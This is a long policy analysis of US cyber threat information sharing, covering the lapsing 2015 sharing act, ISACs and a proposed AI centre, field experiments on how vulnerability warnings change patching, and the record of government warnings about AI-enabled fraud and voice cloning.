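Hardly anyone opposes the law itself. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 to extend it to 2035, and the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. In November 2026, 35 industry groups pressed Congress to extend the protections, according to DiMolfetta's *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (2026). Business groups wanted a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, as Starks explains in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026).

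The obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul wants any long renewal to forbid officials from pressing social media companies to remove lawful speech, and is angry about CISA's past contacts with those companies. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same initials. Peters has sponsored two bills to extend the act to 2035, and Paul has blocked both.

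On 8 December 2026 the House introduced another temporary funding bill, which would keep the government open until 19 March and again extend the act. The act would expire that Friday if Congress did nothing (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). A long renewal looks more likely in 2027, when Democrats will control the Senate and Maggie Hassan, a co-sponsor of one of Peters's bills, will probably take over the committee.

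Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing despite the uncertainty, but thought that some organisations might have put off starting or expanding it. A bank with twenty years' experience of FS-ISAC has habits, contacts and contracts that remain in place if the law lapses. Most AI developers have never shared and have only their lawyers' advice to rely on, so a run of short extensions probably discourages them more than it does the banks.

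The White House tried to fill the gap on 7 December with a memo ordering regulatory agencies to "immediately review" their policies on vulnerabilities and incidents and find ways to encourage voluntary sharing, as Geller reports in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (2026). The effort is to last twelve months. The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information sharing* (2026) describes it as a temporary fix in case Congress doesn't renew the act. Officials were particularly worried about attackers who use AI.

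The memo could go further than the act in one respect. According to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*, a company that comes forward might escape some legal consequences of the incident itself, though it would still have to fix the flaws it reports. But a president can only tell federal agencies how to use the discretion they have, so the memo can't make a court dismiss a customer's lawsuit or stop a state prosecutor or a competitor from bringing an antitrust case. If the act lapses, the memo will therefore do little to reassure a cautious company lawyer.

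### Rooms to talk in

Centres are good at moving data, but some problems require people to meet. From 2006 companies and officials did this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Federal law generally requires committees that advise the government to announce their meetings and open them to the public. CIPAC was exempt, so an electricity company could describe a weakness in its network without revealing it to attackers.

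The Department of Homeland Security abolished CIPAC in March 2025. Companies could still talk to officials one at a time, but a joint meeting that produced advice now risked breaking the rules on openness. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters about plans for a successor. He complained that CIPAC had never explicitly included cybersecurity in its work, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The new body would let CISA convene groups on particular subjects, such as undersea cables, and would include companies that had no clear place in CIPAC. The department set up the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, later in 2026. The wider membership could suit AI developers, since the government has never designated AI as a separate infrastructure sector.

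### A centre for AI

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre for AI, the AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director. It would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry. Cybersecurity Dive expected it to let AI companies exchange information and brief the government on subjects such as self-directed malware and vulnerabilities in AI models.

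IT-ISAC, the centre for the information technology industry, thought the plan unnecessary. It argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that criminals also use phishing, yet nobody has founded a centre for phishing. IT-ISAC's members already discuss AI-related threats in a dedicated forum, and other industries' centres track them too. If the government has intelligence on attackers who use AI, it can already share it with the existing centres.

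IT-ISAC has a stake in the answer, but it is probably right about attacks on ordinary companies. A bank needs to block a fake invoice whether a person or a model wrote it, and FS-ISAC knows better than a new AI centre would which systems banks run. The argument is weaker for what developers learn about their own models. Only a few companies have this information, and the people who could act on a finding about pathogens work in public health and in firms that make DNA to order. They don't belong to IT-ISAC and might not join an AI centre built around cybersecurity either.

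A new centre wouldn't change the legal protections, because the 2015 sharing act protects certain kinds of information no matter which organisation handles it. Developers also don't need the government's permission to start one. President Obama's executive order *Promoting Private Sector Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015) encouraged companies to form voluntary sharing organisations, which need not be organised by industry.

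In February 2026 the official plan was still what Andersen called a "pre-decisional memo". Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he knew of no launch date and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. It is unclear whether the centre has since opened. Meanwhile, the administration has put much of its effort into other bodies, including a federal clearinghouse and an AI task force on which CISA has no visible role, as Geller notes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). On 12 November the task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026).

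Companies that want to report an AI incident can use the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025. CISA wrote it with AI developers, security companies and foreign agencies after two practice exercises. It includes a checklist of what to send when someone attacks an AI system or finds a flaw in one, such as which system is affected, how the company noticed and what traces the attacker left. It also explains what CISA will do with the report and how the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects the sender. A developer could easily complete the checklist if its model had leaked users' data, but would have to leave most of it blank if the model had designed a pathogen without any attack or software fault.

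## Do warnings change what defenders do?

A report to an information-sharing centre protects nobody until someone installs an update, blocks an address or disconnects a machine. Researchers can measure how often that happens, because many software flaws can be detected over the internet. They scan for vulnerable machines, warn a random selection of the owners and scan again a few weeks later. If the warned owners have fixed more of their machines than the owners who weren't warned, the warning probably caused the difference.

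### Experiments with vulnerable machines

Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL software that encrypts much of the web's traffic, let strangers read pieces of a server's memory. It became public on 7 April 2014 and drew enormous press attention. Three weeks later, a group of academic researchers, some at the University of Michigan, still found almost 590,000 vulnerable machines. They excluded devices that owners probably couldn't update, and traced about 213,000 other machines to 4,648 contact addresses. They emailed a random half of these addresses on 28 April and the rest on 7 May.

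Within a day of the first mailing, 21% of the contacts in the first group had begun patching, compared with 11% of those still waiting for their email. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. Both groups levelled off at about 57% after the second mailing. An unsolicited email therefore prompted many people to patch who had ignored three weeks of headlines or had not realised that their own machines were affected. The second group waited only nine days, so it is unclear how many of these people would eventually have patched without an email.

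In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) tested whom to warn about security problems and how much to tell them. They had found three kinds of problem. About 46,000 industrial control systems, which run things like factory equipment and the heating of large buildings, were open to anyone on the internet. Firewalls on 181,000 servers and routers blocked intruders under the old system of internet addresses but not under the new one. Attackers could also use 84,000 misconfigured machines to flood other people's websites with traffic.

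Li and colleagues sent some warnings straight to the address that each network's operator lists for complaints. They sent others to the country's national response team, or to US-CERT, an American federal team that is now part of CISA, and asked these teams to pass them on. Two days after the emails about firewalls, 9.8% of the operators who were sent detailed warnings directly had fixed at least one machine. The figure was 3.1% for operators whose warnings went through national teams and 1.4% for those whose warnings went through US-CERT, which was no better than sending nothing. The researchers suspect that US-CERT never forwarded the data, and one national team told them that it had received none.

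After two weeks, operators who got a detailed email directly were 2.4 times as likely as the comparison group to have acted on the firewall problem, and three times as likely to have acted on the problem with the industrial systems. But at most 18% of them acted. For the machines that could be used to flood other websites with traffic, no version of the warning had a measurable effect. Attackers were already using those machines, and earlier campaigns had warned about the same problem, so the remaining owners were probably the ones least inclined to act on a warning.

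The evidence that detail helped is weaker than the evidence for direct contact. Long emails were about 55% more effective than short ones after two days, but the gap then narrowed, and it was too small for the researchers to rule out chance. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) lists several other experiments in which more detailed messages led to more repairs, so detail probably does help.

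*Hey, You Have a Problem*, by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, describes a similar experiment run in early 2016 on 44,790 websites. All but 925 used WordPress, a program for building websites, and had known flaws that an update would remove. The other 925 were among the world's 10,000 most visited sites and had flaws of their own, which the owners apparently didn't know about. The researchers randomly split the sites into five groups, warned four of them by different routes, and sent the fifth no warning.

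A month after the warnings, 25.8% of the warned WordPress sites were safe, compared with 23.3% of the unwarned ones. The warnings added little because people often update WordPress for other reasons. The gap was much wider among the popular sites, where 12.6% of the warned sites were safe, compared with 2.2% of the unwarned ones. The 12.6% slightly overstates the effect, because nine of the warned sites used the same faulty script from an outside supplier, and one repair fixed all nine. Without them the figure would be about 11%, still five times the rate for unwarned sites. A warning seems to add most when the recipient has no other way to learn of the flaw.

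### Why most recipients did nothing

Most of these warnings probably never reached anyone who could act on them. Recipients opened only 5.8% of the reports that Stock and colleagues prepared (2,064 of 35,832). For half of the WordPress sites, every message the researchers sent to standard addresses such as "webmaster" or "security" bounced. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes finding reliable contact details as a continuing problem for anyone who has to warn thousands of owners at once.

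Even people who read a warning often did not fix the problem. In Stock and colleagues' experiment, about 40% of the sites whose owners had opened the report were later safe. Li and colleagues put full instructions on a website, and at most 40% of the operators who visited it fixed anything. Most of those who acted repaired only some of their machines. A month later, the researchers sent a reminder to a random half of the operators who had not reacted to a detailed email, and it made no difference.

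In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues investigated why warnings went unanswered, using a second experiment in 2017 on more than 24,000 websites. They tried six kinds of email, including one with a digital signature to prove who had sent it and a friendly one that only asked for the right person to talk to. Spam filters stopped some messages, and some recipients distrusted the ones that arrived. Others knew about the flaw and still hesitated to fix it.

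The distrust is understandable, because an email from a stranger who reports a fault in your website and asks you to click a link looks like phishing. German and Dutch operators were less likely to act on Li and colleagues' emails when the emails were in their own language, perhaps because it seemed odd for an American university to write in German or Dutch. One hosting company threatened to sue Stock's university unless it stopped checking the company's network.

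Companies that could pass a warning on often have little reason to enforce it. Many web hosting companies don't watch closely for abuse or make customers repair their sites, according to *Behind the Curtain* (2025). They believe that a break-in at one customer's site can't harm the rest of their system. Some owners also can't do the work. *Am I Infected?* (2025), a paper about a service for checking home devices, cites a survey of 17 people with infected devices in which only four managed to complete every step of the clean-up.

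### Letters, lawyers and locked connections

Researchers had better results when the warning was harder to dismiss. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) found that paper letters worked better than emails. Stock and colleagues had earlier found post, telephone and social media no more promising than email, but they tried these only on owners who had already ignored their emails, which is a much harder test.

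The sender and the stated reason can matter as much as the medium. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* covers websites that used a visitor-counting tool in a way that could break privacy law. Of the owners who received a warning, 56.6% corrected the setting, compared with 9.2% of those who didn't. The rate was 76.3% for a letter from legal researchers that presented the fault as a breach of the law, and 33.9% for an email from computer scientists that presented it as a privacy problem. The correction was easy, so these figures are too optimistic for a flaw that takes a week to repair, but that doesn't explain the large gap between the two messages, because the task was the same for both.

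An internet provider can go further and disconnect the customer. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) calls the results of earlier notification campaigns disappointing and tests quarantine instead. A provider cut off customers with vulnerable equipment from most of the internet and showed them a page explaining what to do. Of these customers, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who only got an email, even though the quarantined customers could release themselves without fixing it. More than half of the customers who heard nothing also stopped appearing in the scans, often because their equipment was online only some of the time.

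Quarantine had a larger advantage in a campaign against Mirai, malicious software that takes over home cameras and routers. *Am I Infected?* reports that most quarantined customers cleaned their devices, while emails alone had no observable effect. An infected camera keeps working, so its owner can easily ignore an email about it.

National response teams can also do much better than Li and colleagues found. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes three campaigns about servers that let strangers alter internet address records. In the last one, the researchers wrote to 168 national teams and linked to a page where each could compare its progress with that of other countries. By the end of the campaigns, 98% of the vulnerable domains and 54% of the vulnerable servers had been fixed. The last campaign left no country unwarned for comparison, and the work spanned two calendar years, so some of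 those repairs would have happened anyway. About 2% of the teams replied that such problems were outside their mandate.

### Software makers under a deadline

Website owners can only install fixes that someone else has written. The threat of publication seems to push the companies that write fixes to release them sooner, as intended. In 2010, Ashish Arora and colleagues studied records from the CERT Coordination Center and a public database of flaws. They estimated that once a flaw became public, a vendor without a fix was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one on any given day. Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster, and they responded more slowly when someone other than the Center disclosed the flaw.

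People did not choose at random which flaws to publish and which to keep secret, though. They may publish early when they know a fix is nearly ready, or when attacks have already begun and are making the vendor hurry. Arora and colleagues could allow for a flaw's severity and the type of vendor, but not everything the finder and vendor knew.

More recent figures from Google's Project Zero are consistent with their result. Between 2019 and 2021, vendors fixed about 93% of the 376 flaws it reported under its 90-day deadline. In 2021, fixes took 52 days on average. The figures include no comparison group of vendors without a deadline, but they suggest that software makers respond to warnings more readily than website owners do. A vendor has a security team that reads the reports it receives, and its customers will soon find out if it doesn't act on them.

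### Repair times on the known-exploited list

CISA's list of known exploited software flaws is the public warning with the most data on how defenders respond. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used scans of more than a million organisations by the security company Bitsight. Organisations took 174 days to fix half of the listed flaws that Bitsight found, and 621 days to fix half of the others. Listed flaws were fixed about three and a half times as fast, but this comparison alone doesn't show that listing them was the cause.

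CISA doesn't choose flaws at random, so companies may fix listed flaws faster for reasons other than the listing. Suppose CISA lists a flaw in a popular brand of firewall on a Monday. By then the maker has probably emailed its customers, the trade press has covered the attacks, and security staff at other companies have discussed them. A company that patches on Tuesday counts as a success for the list, even if nobody there has looked at it. CISA also lists only flaws that have a remedy. Some unlisted flaws may have none, which would lengthen the average repair time for that group however conscientious the owners were.

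Severity explains part of the gap. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in Edwards's sample had the highest severity rating, compared with 30% of the others. Organisations fixed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast when the flaws were listed, and flaws one step below critical 1.8 times as fast. For medium flaws there was almost no difference. If organisations were responding mainly to the listing, the difference should have been largest for medium flaws, because readers wouldn't expect attackers to be using a flaw with such a mild score. Many organisations apparently still set their priorities by the severity score, even when a flaw is listed.

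Comparing federal agencies with other organisations avoids some of these problems, since both groups face the same flaws and read the same list, but the deadlines bind only the agencies. Edwards found that agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws on time than other organisations did. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met it 53.6% of the time and other organisations 34.2%. SecurityWeek notes that the directive then in force required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that were late. The reporting requirement may therefore have been enough to speed up repairs, though agencies still missed nearly half of the one-week deadlines.

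Part of the agencies' lead may be due to their size rather than the directive. Large organisations tend to fix listed flaws faster than small ones, and many federal agencies are very large. But Edwards found that government as a whole was slow, which suggests that the state and local bodies the directive did not cover were considerably slower than the federal agencies.

The most recent data are less encouraging. According to Verizon figures reported by CyberScoop, more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives the underlying numbers from the security company Qualys, which counts every copy of a listed flaw on its customers' machines. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 27% of the copies remained in 2024 and 35% in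 2025.

Organisations fixed more copies in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number they had to fix had grown from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Some of that growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines. Abbasi concludes that no amount of extra staff can close the gap and that companies need automatic repair, which Qualys sells. A simpler reading is that warnings help busy technicians decide what to fix first but don't give them more time to fix it. CISA seems to have accepted this. In its June 2026 directive, it tells agencies to put off fixing low-risk flaws so that they can fix the dangerous ones quickly.

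The Qualys data also show that in 2025 organisations fixed 64 million copies before CISA had listed the flaw, using the vendors' notices and their own judgement. That was 12% of the total, down from 17% the year before. The list can't have caused those repairs, so crediting it with every fix to a listed flaw overstates its effect.

### Audits of sharing and early warning

Less is known about the programmes that pass threat data between organisations, because auditors have mostly counted how much data participants contribute. In September 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators participants shared through Automated Indicator Sharing, CISA's free feed, fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. One federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting or keeping contributors.

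A fall of that size shows how much the feed depended on a few large contributors, but defenders may hardly have noticed it if most of the missing indicators were stale addresses, like those in the Zimbra advisory. Measuring the lost protection would require counting the attacks that recipients blocked with the feed and would otherwise have missed, which the inspector general did not attempt.

CISA's notices to likely ransomware victims are closer to the university experiments. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment. Under a pilot programme that began in 2023, CISA scans for devices with flaws that these gangs are known to use and writes to the owners. It sent 1,754 notices that year and later found that the owners had patched, shielded or disconnected the device in 852 cases, or 49%. That is a far higher rate than the university researchers achieved with email. A letter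 from the government is more credible than one from a stranger, and CISA can often find a named contact.

But CISA had no comparison group. Nearly a quarter of the WordPress owners who heard nothing from Stock and colleagues were safe after a month, so some of the 852 repairs would surely have happened without the notice. CISA could measure its own effect with little extra work. When it has more notices than its staff can send in a day, it could send them in random order and use the recipients still waiting as a comparison group. The Heartbleed researchers did much the same with their two mailings.

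CISA also phones or emails organisations when a tip suggests that a ransomware gang has broken in but has not yet locked the files. It sent more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023. The victim may have only hours to act, and intruders who have got that far seldom leave on their own. If the victim then finds and removes them, it is reasonable to credit the warning, even without an experiment. But CISA chooses which successes to describe, and there is no public count of the victims who were warned and lost their files anyway.

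### Warnings that name no flaw and no fix

In these studies, warnings worked best when they reached the person in charge of a particular machine and called for one repair that this person knew how to make. It also helped if the recipient could not have heard the news elsewhere, had reason to trust the sender and stood to lose something by waiting. A warning that AI models have become better at finding software flaws usually has few of these advantages. The June 2026 statement by the heads of five cybersecurity agencies was credible, but no single update would have dealt with the danger it described.

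The response to Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, suggests how people act when the danger is less definite. Updating OpenSSL fixed the flaw, but an attacker might already have used it to steal the server's secret key. Security experts therefore told owners to replace both the key and the certificate that identified their website, and to cancel the old certificate. Among popular websites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, 73% of machines had the update within a month, but only 10% of sites had a new certificate. One in seven of the sites that replaced the certificate kept the same key, which left them unprotected if that key had been stolen.

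Owners could see that the software was faulty, but they could not check whether a key had been stolen. Replacing the key was also more trouble than fixing the software and sometimes cost money, so uncertainty was probably not the only reason they skipped it. Even so, these owners had heard of the danger, believed it and fixed the software. A hospital that reads about what a new AI model can do has even less evidence to act on.

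Some owners know about a specific flaw but have no practical way to fix it. Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, studied how the known-exploited list applies to factories and utilities, which often can't interrupt a physical process to install an update. Most of the entries could affect these sites, but only 13% included a workaround or another protection besides the patch.

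No published experiment appears to have tested a warning that names neither a flaw nor a fix. Researchers usually count a warning as successful when the flaw disappears from their scans, which doesn't work if the warning gives them no flaw to look for. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) criticizes the lack of an established method even for ordinary notification studies.

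An agency could run a trial by sending a warning about AI-assisted attacks to half of a country's water utilities, and to the other half a month later. It could then use internet scans to compare how quickly each group installed its next few security updates. This would show whether a general warning makes people do familiar work faster. The method wouldn't work for a warning about pathogens, because an internet scan can't detect whether firms that make DNA to order have started checking their customers more carefully.

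## What have warnings about AI-enabled fraud achieved?

In fraud warnings, agencies usually advise people to distrust a voice, a face or a message rather than to install a software update, so nobody can scan the internet afterwards to see who followed the advice. US agencies have issued such warnings about AI since at least March 2023, when the Federal Trade Commission told consumers that scammers were cloning the voices of relatives in trouble. Most notices since then have gone to the general public, and the agencies can't tell who read them. The US Treasury can track responses to its warnings better because it can count what banks report after it warns them.

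### The main notices

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2024) alerted banks to deepfakes on 13 November 2024. Criminals had used AI to alter or invent driving licences and passports, passed banks' identity checks with them, and used the new accounts to collect and launder money from other frauds. FinCEN recommended stronger logins and live checks on camera, but conceded that criminals can fake the live video too.

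Three weeks later, the FBI published a notice for the general public, *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024). It covers text, images, voices and video in turn, with examples such as chatbots on fake investment sites and a short clip of a relative's voice asking for money in an emergency. The FBI told families to agree on a secret word, and told people who get a suspicious call to hang up, look up the number themselves and ring back. It also told people to look for distorted hands and odd shadows in images and video, and to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words.

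In May 2025 the FBI warned that someone had been impersonating senior US officials since April in texts and AI-generated voice messages, often sent to other officials and their contacts. After building rapport, the sender might suggest moving to another messaging app and send a link that gave the attackers access to the target's account. The FBI updated the warning in December because the impersonation was continuing. According to the text reposted by Long Island Life & Politics, the FBI had by then traced the activity back to 2023, so the first warning came well over a year after the campaign began.

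By 2026 scammers were imitating the FBI. On 20 July the FBI described AI-generated videos in which one of its senior leaders appears to urge fraud victims to file a complaint. An accompanying link goes to a copy of the FBI's complaint website, where a short form asks for a name, phone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss. A scammer then contacts the victim, usually offering to recover the money. This is awkward for the FBI because nearly all its public notices end by asking victims to report to the real website.

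The Federal Communications Commission issued a much simpler warning the next day. It told consumers that banks never call or text customers asking them to move their money to protect it. Customers can apply that rule without judging whether a caller's voice is real.

European agencies have written more for governments and companies than for individual victims. In January 2024 Britain's NCSC predicted that within about two years AI would make it difficult for anyone, however knowledgeable, to tell whether an email or password reset request was genuine. Europol's 2025 assessment of serious and organised crime warned that voice cloning and live video deepfakes were enabling new forms of fraud and extortion. Neither document offers the public much practical advice, but the NCSC's prediction casts doubt on advice to spot fraudulent messages by their mistakes.

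### How a warning to banks comes back as data

Suppose a new customer of an online bank looks about 25 in his licence photo, but the licence gives his birth year as 1961. During the live identity check, he uses a webcam plugin that can play recorded video. Within a week, he receives several large payments and forwards them to a cryptocurrency exchange.

All three details are among the nine red flags in the deepfake alert. Others include a customer who blames technical glitches and asks to switch communication channels, and a face that appears in an online gallery of AI-generated portraits. FinCEN cautions that no single flag proves fraud, so the bank has to consider the flags alongside whatever else it knows about the customer.

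The bank would have to report this customer even if FinCEN had never written about deepfakes. US law requires many financial companies to file a suspicious activity report when a doubtful transaction passes a few thousand dollars. Banks and other deposit-takers filed 1.5 million such reports about fraud in 2024, according to American Banker's *Fraud and scams plateaued but got more expensive in 2024*. The law also protects the bank from customer lawsuits over the report. This protection is more settled than the one companies get from the 2015 sharing act, which keeps expiring.

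In its alert, FinCEN asked banks to label reports of suspected deepfake fraud by writing the key term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in a set field and again in the written account, along with the key term for any other kind of fraud involved. Financial companies filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Without a shared label, an analyst searching for deepfakes would have to guess every phrase a compliance officer might use for a fake photograph. Testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2024) explains that the terms help both FinCEN and the police find reports on a particular subject.

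FinCEN then studies the labelled reports and publishes what it learns. The best example is its work on "pig butchering", in which a scammer befriends or courts someone online and persuades them to make a fake cryptocurrency investment. FinCEN issued an alert and a key term for these scams on 8 September 2023. By the end of 2025 it had 33,904 reports to analyse, covering about $12.7 billion. It published the analysis on 3 September 2026, along with a new alert and new red flags.

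According to The Record's *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports*, about 1,300 institutions had contributed reports, and each had usually seen only one stage of a scam. For example, a bank may see a customer wire her retirement savings to a cryptocurrency exchange, while the exchange sees the coins leave for an unknown address. Only someone with both reports can connect the two transfers. The analysis also found that people over 60 accounted for only about a quarter of the reports, a smaller share than commonly believed.

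A FinCEN alert is a considerably stronger instrument than a public announcement. FinCEN writes to companies that employ staff to read its alerts, must file reports anyway and can face heavy fines if they don't. The only extra work it asks of them is to type a key term twice. In its December 2024 announcement, by contrast, the FBI asked victims to report but gave them no label to use, and most people who were cheated had probably never read the notice.

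Reports can also help victims recover money even if nobody heeds the warning. FinCEN uses them to ask foreign authorities to freeze stolen money, and in fiscal 2025 its partners froze $182.2 million of the $362.6 million that victims and their banks reported to this programme. Victims got back $95.5 million, about a quarter of the amount reported.

The process is slow, though. The pig-butchering analysis came out almost three years after the corresponding alert, and a similar one on the financial abuse of older people took 22 months. American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise* reported in 2024 that using the key term would get banks' reports into an expected analysis of deepfake fraud. As of late June 2026, FinCEN's list of such studies, *Financial Trend Analyses*, had none on deepfakes. The Treasury Department's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment*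 (2026) repeats the findings of the 2024 alert and gives no count of reports labelled with the key term. FinCEN's *Dating or Defrauding* (2026), a reminder about romance scams, refers banks to the same alert for instructions. Voice and image generators have improved a great deal since November 2024, so a bank that relies on the alert's nine red flags may be looking for faults that newer fakes no longer have.

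Financial companies filed more than 155,000 reports in the year after FinCEN's 2022 advisory on the abuse of older people. That total reflects both crime and banks learning to recognise and label it, and the figure alone doesn't show how much is due to each. Deepfakes are even harder to count, because a bank can only label a fake it has noticed. Banks often found the fake documents when they reviewed a customer's file again after opening the account, and the most convincing forgeries may never be counted.

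Banks may also start reporting less. FinCEN's director told Congress in July that the agency didn't want banks spending money on reports of little or no value to the police (Gacki, 2026, *Opening Statement of Andrea Gacki*). That is reasonable, since a bank that fears a fine will report almost anything. But a single fake licence on a small account is easy to dismiss as low-value, and FinCEN can recognise a new method only if it receives many such reports. Her statement covers fraud at some length and doesn't mention AI. FinCEN evidently still favours the labelling method, which it used again in July for fraud against federal student aid (FinCEN, 2026).

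### How much fraud involves AI?

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans $893 million* puts the total for all complaints that year at 1,008,597, with losses of $20.877 billion. AI-related complaints therefore made up about 2% of all complaints and about 4% of losses.

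The FBI counted a complaint as "AI-related" if it "contained references to" AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. A victim who sent money to a cloned voice and still believes the caller was a human impostor won't mention AI, so the complaint isn't counted. The FBI accepts that its figure may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls it "a floor, not a ceiling".

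The $893 million total may not be a minimum either. Investment scams account for $632 million of it, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Scammers often sell fake investments by promising that an AI program will do the trading. A victim would naturally mention AI in the complaint, even if the criminals had used only a website and a telephone. Unless the FBI removes these cases, its AI fraud total includes ordinary fraud in which AI was just part of the sales pitch.

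The same concentration explains why the average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams cause large losses with or without AI. In 2024, the people who reported them lost $137,000 on average.

The trend is just as hard to interpret. The FBI counted a little over 9,000 AI complaints in the first seven months of 2025, so it must have received about 13,000 in the last five, or twice as many per month. Criminals may have been using AI more. Victims may also have become more likely to suspect it, perhaps because of the FBI's warnings, or the FBI may have changed how it searched for these complaints.

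The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, out of $148 billion for all online scams and crimes, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's figures. The Federation seems to have multiplied the FBI's AI figure by the same factor as its total. This accounts for victims who never file a complaint, but not for those who file one without knowing that AI was involved.

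Total fraud losses have kept rising through three years of warnings. Losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission reached $15.9 billion in 2025, up 27.5% in a year, according to Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee Republicans' report calls for coordinated approach* (2026). The increase doesn't prove that the warnings failed, since losses might have risen faster without them.

### Do warned people fall for fewer scams?

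Experiments with ordinary scams suggest that a warning helps for a while. *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (Scheibe, Notthoff and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of people who had already been victims of telephone fraud. Callers warned some of them about one scam and others about a different one. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant who had been a telemarketer called both groups and tried the first scam.

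Both warnings made people less likely to agree outright. People warned about the same scam they were later offered were more likely to refuse flatly, while those warned about a different scam tended only to express doubts. But by the fourth week the specific warning had become less effective, while the warning about a different scam had not. This is a single experiment, and a personal phone call is a much stronger warning than a web page. Still, it gives agencies some reason to teach habits that apply to every scam instead of describing each new one in detail.

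Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022) tested a cheaper method in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* They showed members of a national survey panel a short text or video about investment fraud and later asked how they would respond to various hypothetical offers, some of them fraudulent. The lesson made people less interested in the fraudulent offers. After three months, the effect remained only in people who had received a reminder. People may also respond differently to a real offer when a new friend is urging them to invest their savings.

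Companies have tested training more thoroughly, because they can send their own staff fake phishing emails and record who clicks. At a German public authority, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) found that employees were still better at spotting phishing four months after a lesson, but not after six. In the largest recent trial, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system through ten fake campaigns over eight months. Staff who received training after clicking a bad link fell for the fake emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. Most of the trained staff had looked at the training page for a minute or less.

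In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) even found that this kind of training could make employees more likely to click, possibly because they assumed that the company was protecting them. A button for reporting suspicious emails was more useful. In the same 15-month experiment, with more than 14,000 employees, enough staff pressed it quickly enough for the company to detect new phishing campaigns. Most employees didn't have to become experts, as long as a few reported what they noticed and the company acted on it. FinCEN's system depends on much the same combination of reporting and follow-up.

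Banks also warn customers directly, often just before a payment goes through. In a poll for the American Bankers Association, 96% of respondents who had received a fraud alert found it valuable. The poll doesn't show how many payments the alerts prevent.

### When the clone sounds real

These experiments tested scams with some recognisable feature, such as an offer that was too good or a link that looked wrong, but a cloned voice may have none. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played real and synthetic speech to 529 people for *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes*. Listeners spotted the synthetic clips 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand improved their results only slightly. They also knew they were listening for fakes, unlike a parent woken at night by a call from what sounds like their crying child.

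Voice cloning has since improved. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners took a clone and a recording of the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified AI-generated voices as artificial about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The FBI's advice to listen closely therefore has little to support it. About four in ten voice clones would fool people who relied on their ears, and those listeners would then have a reason to trust the caller. The FBI partly admits this in its July 2026 notice, where it tells readers to listen for differences in tone but adds in the same sentence that a clone and a real voice "can sound nearly identical". The advice has spread to other agencies, including the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, which gives it in *Criminals Increasing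 Use of Generative AI to Commit Fraud*.

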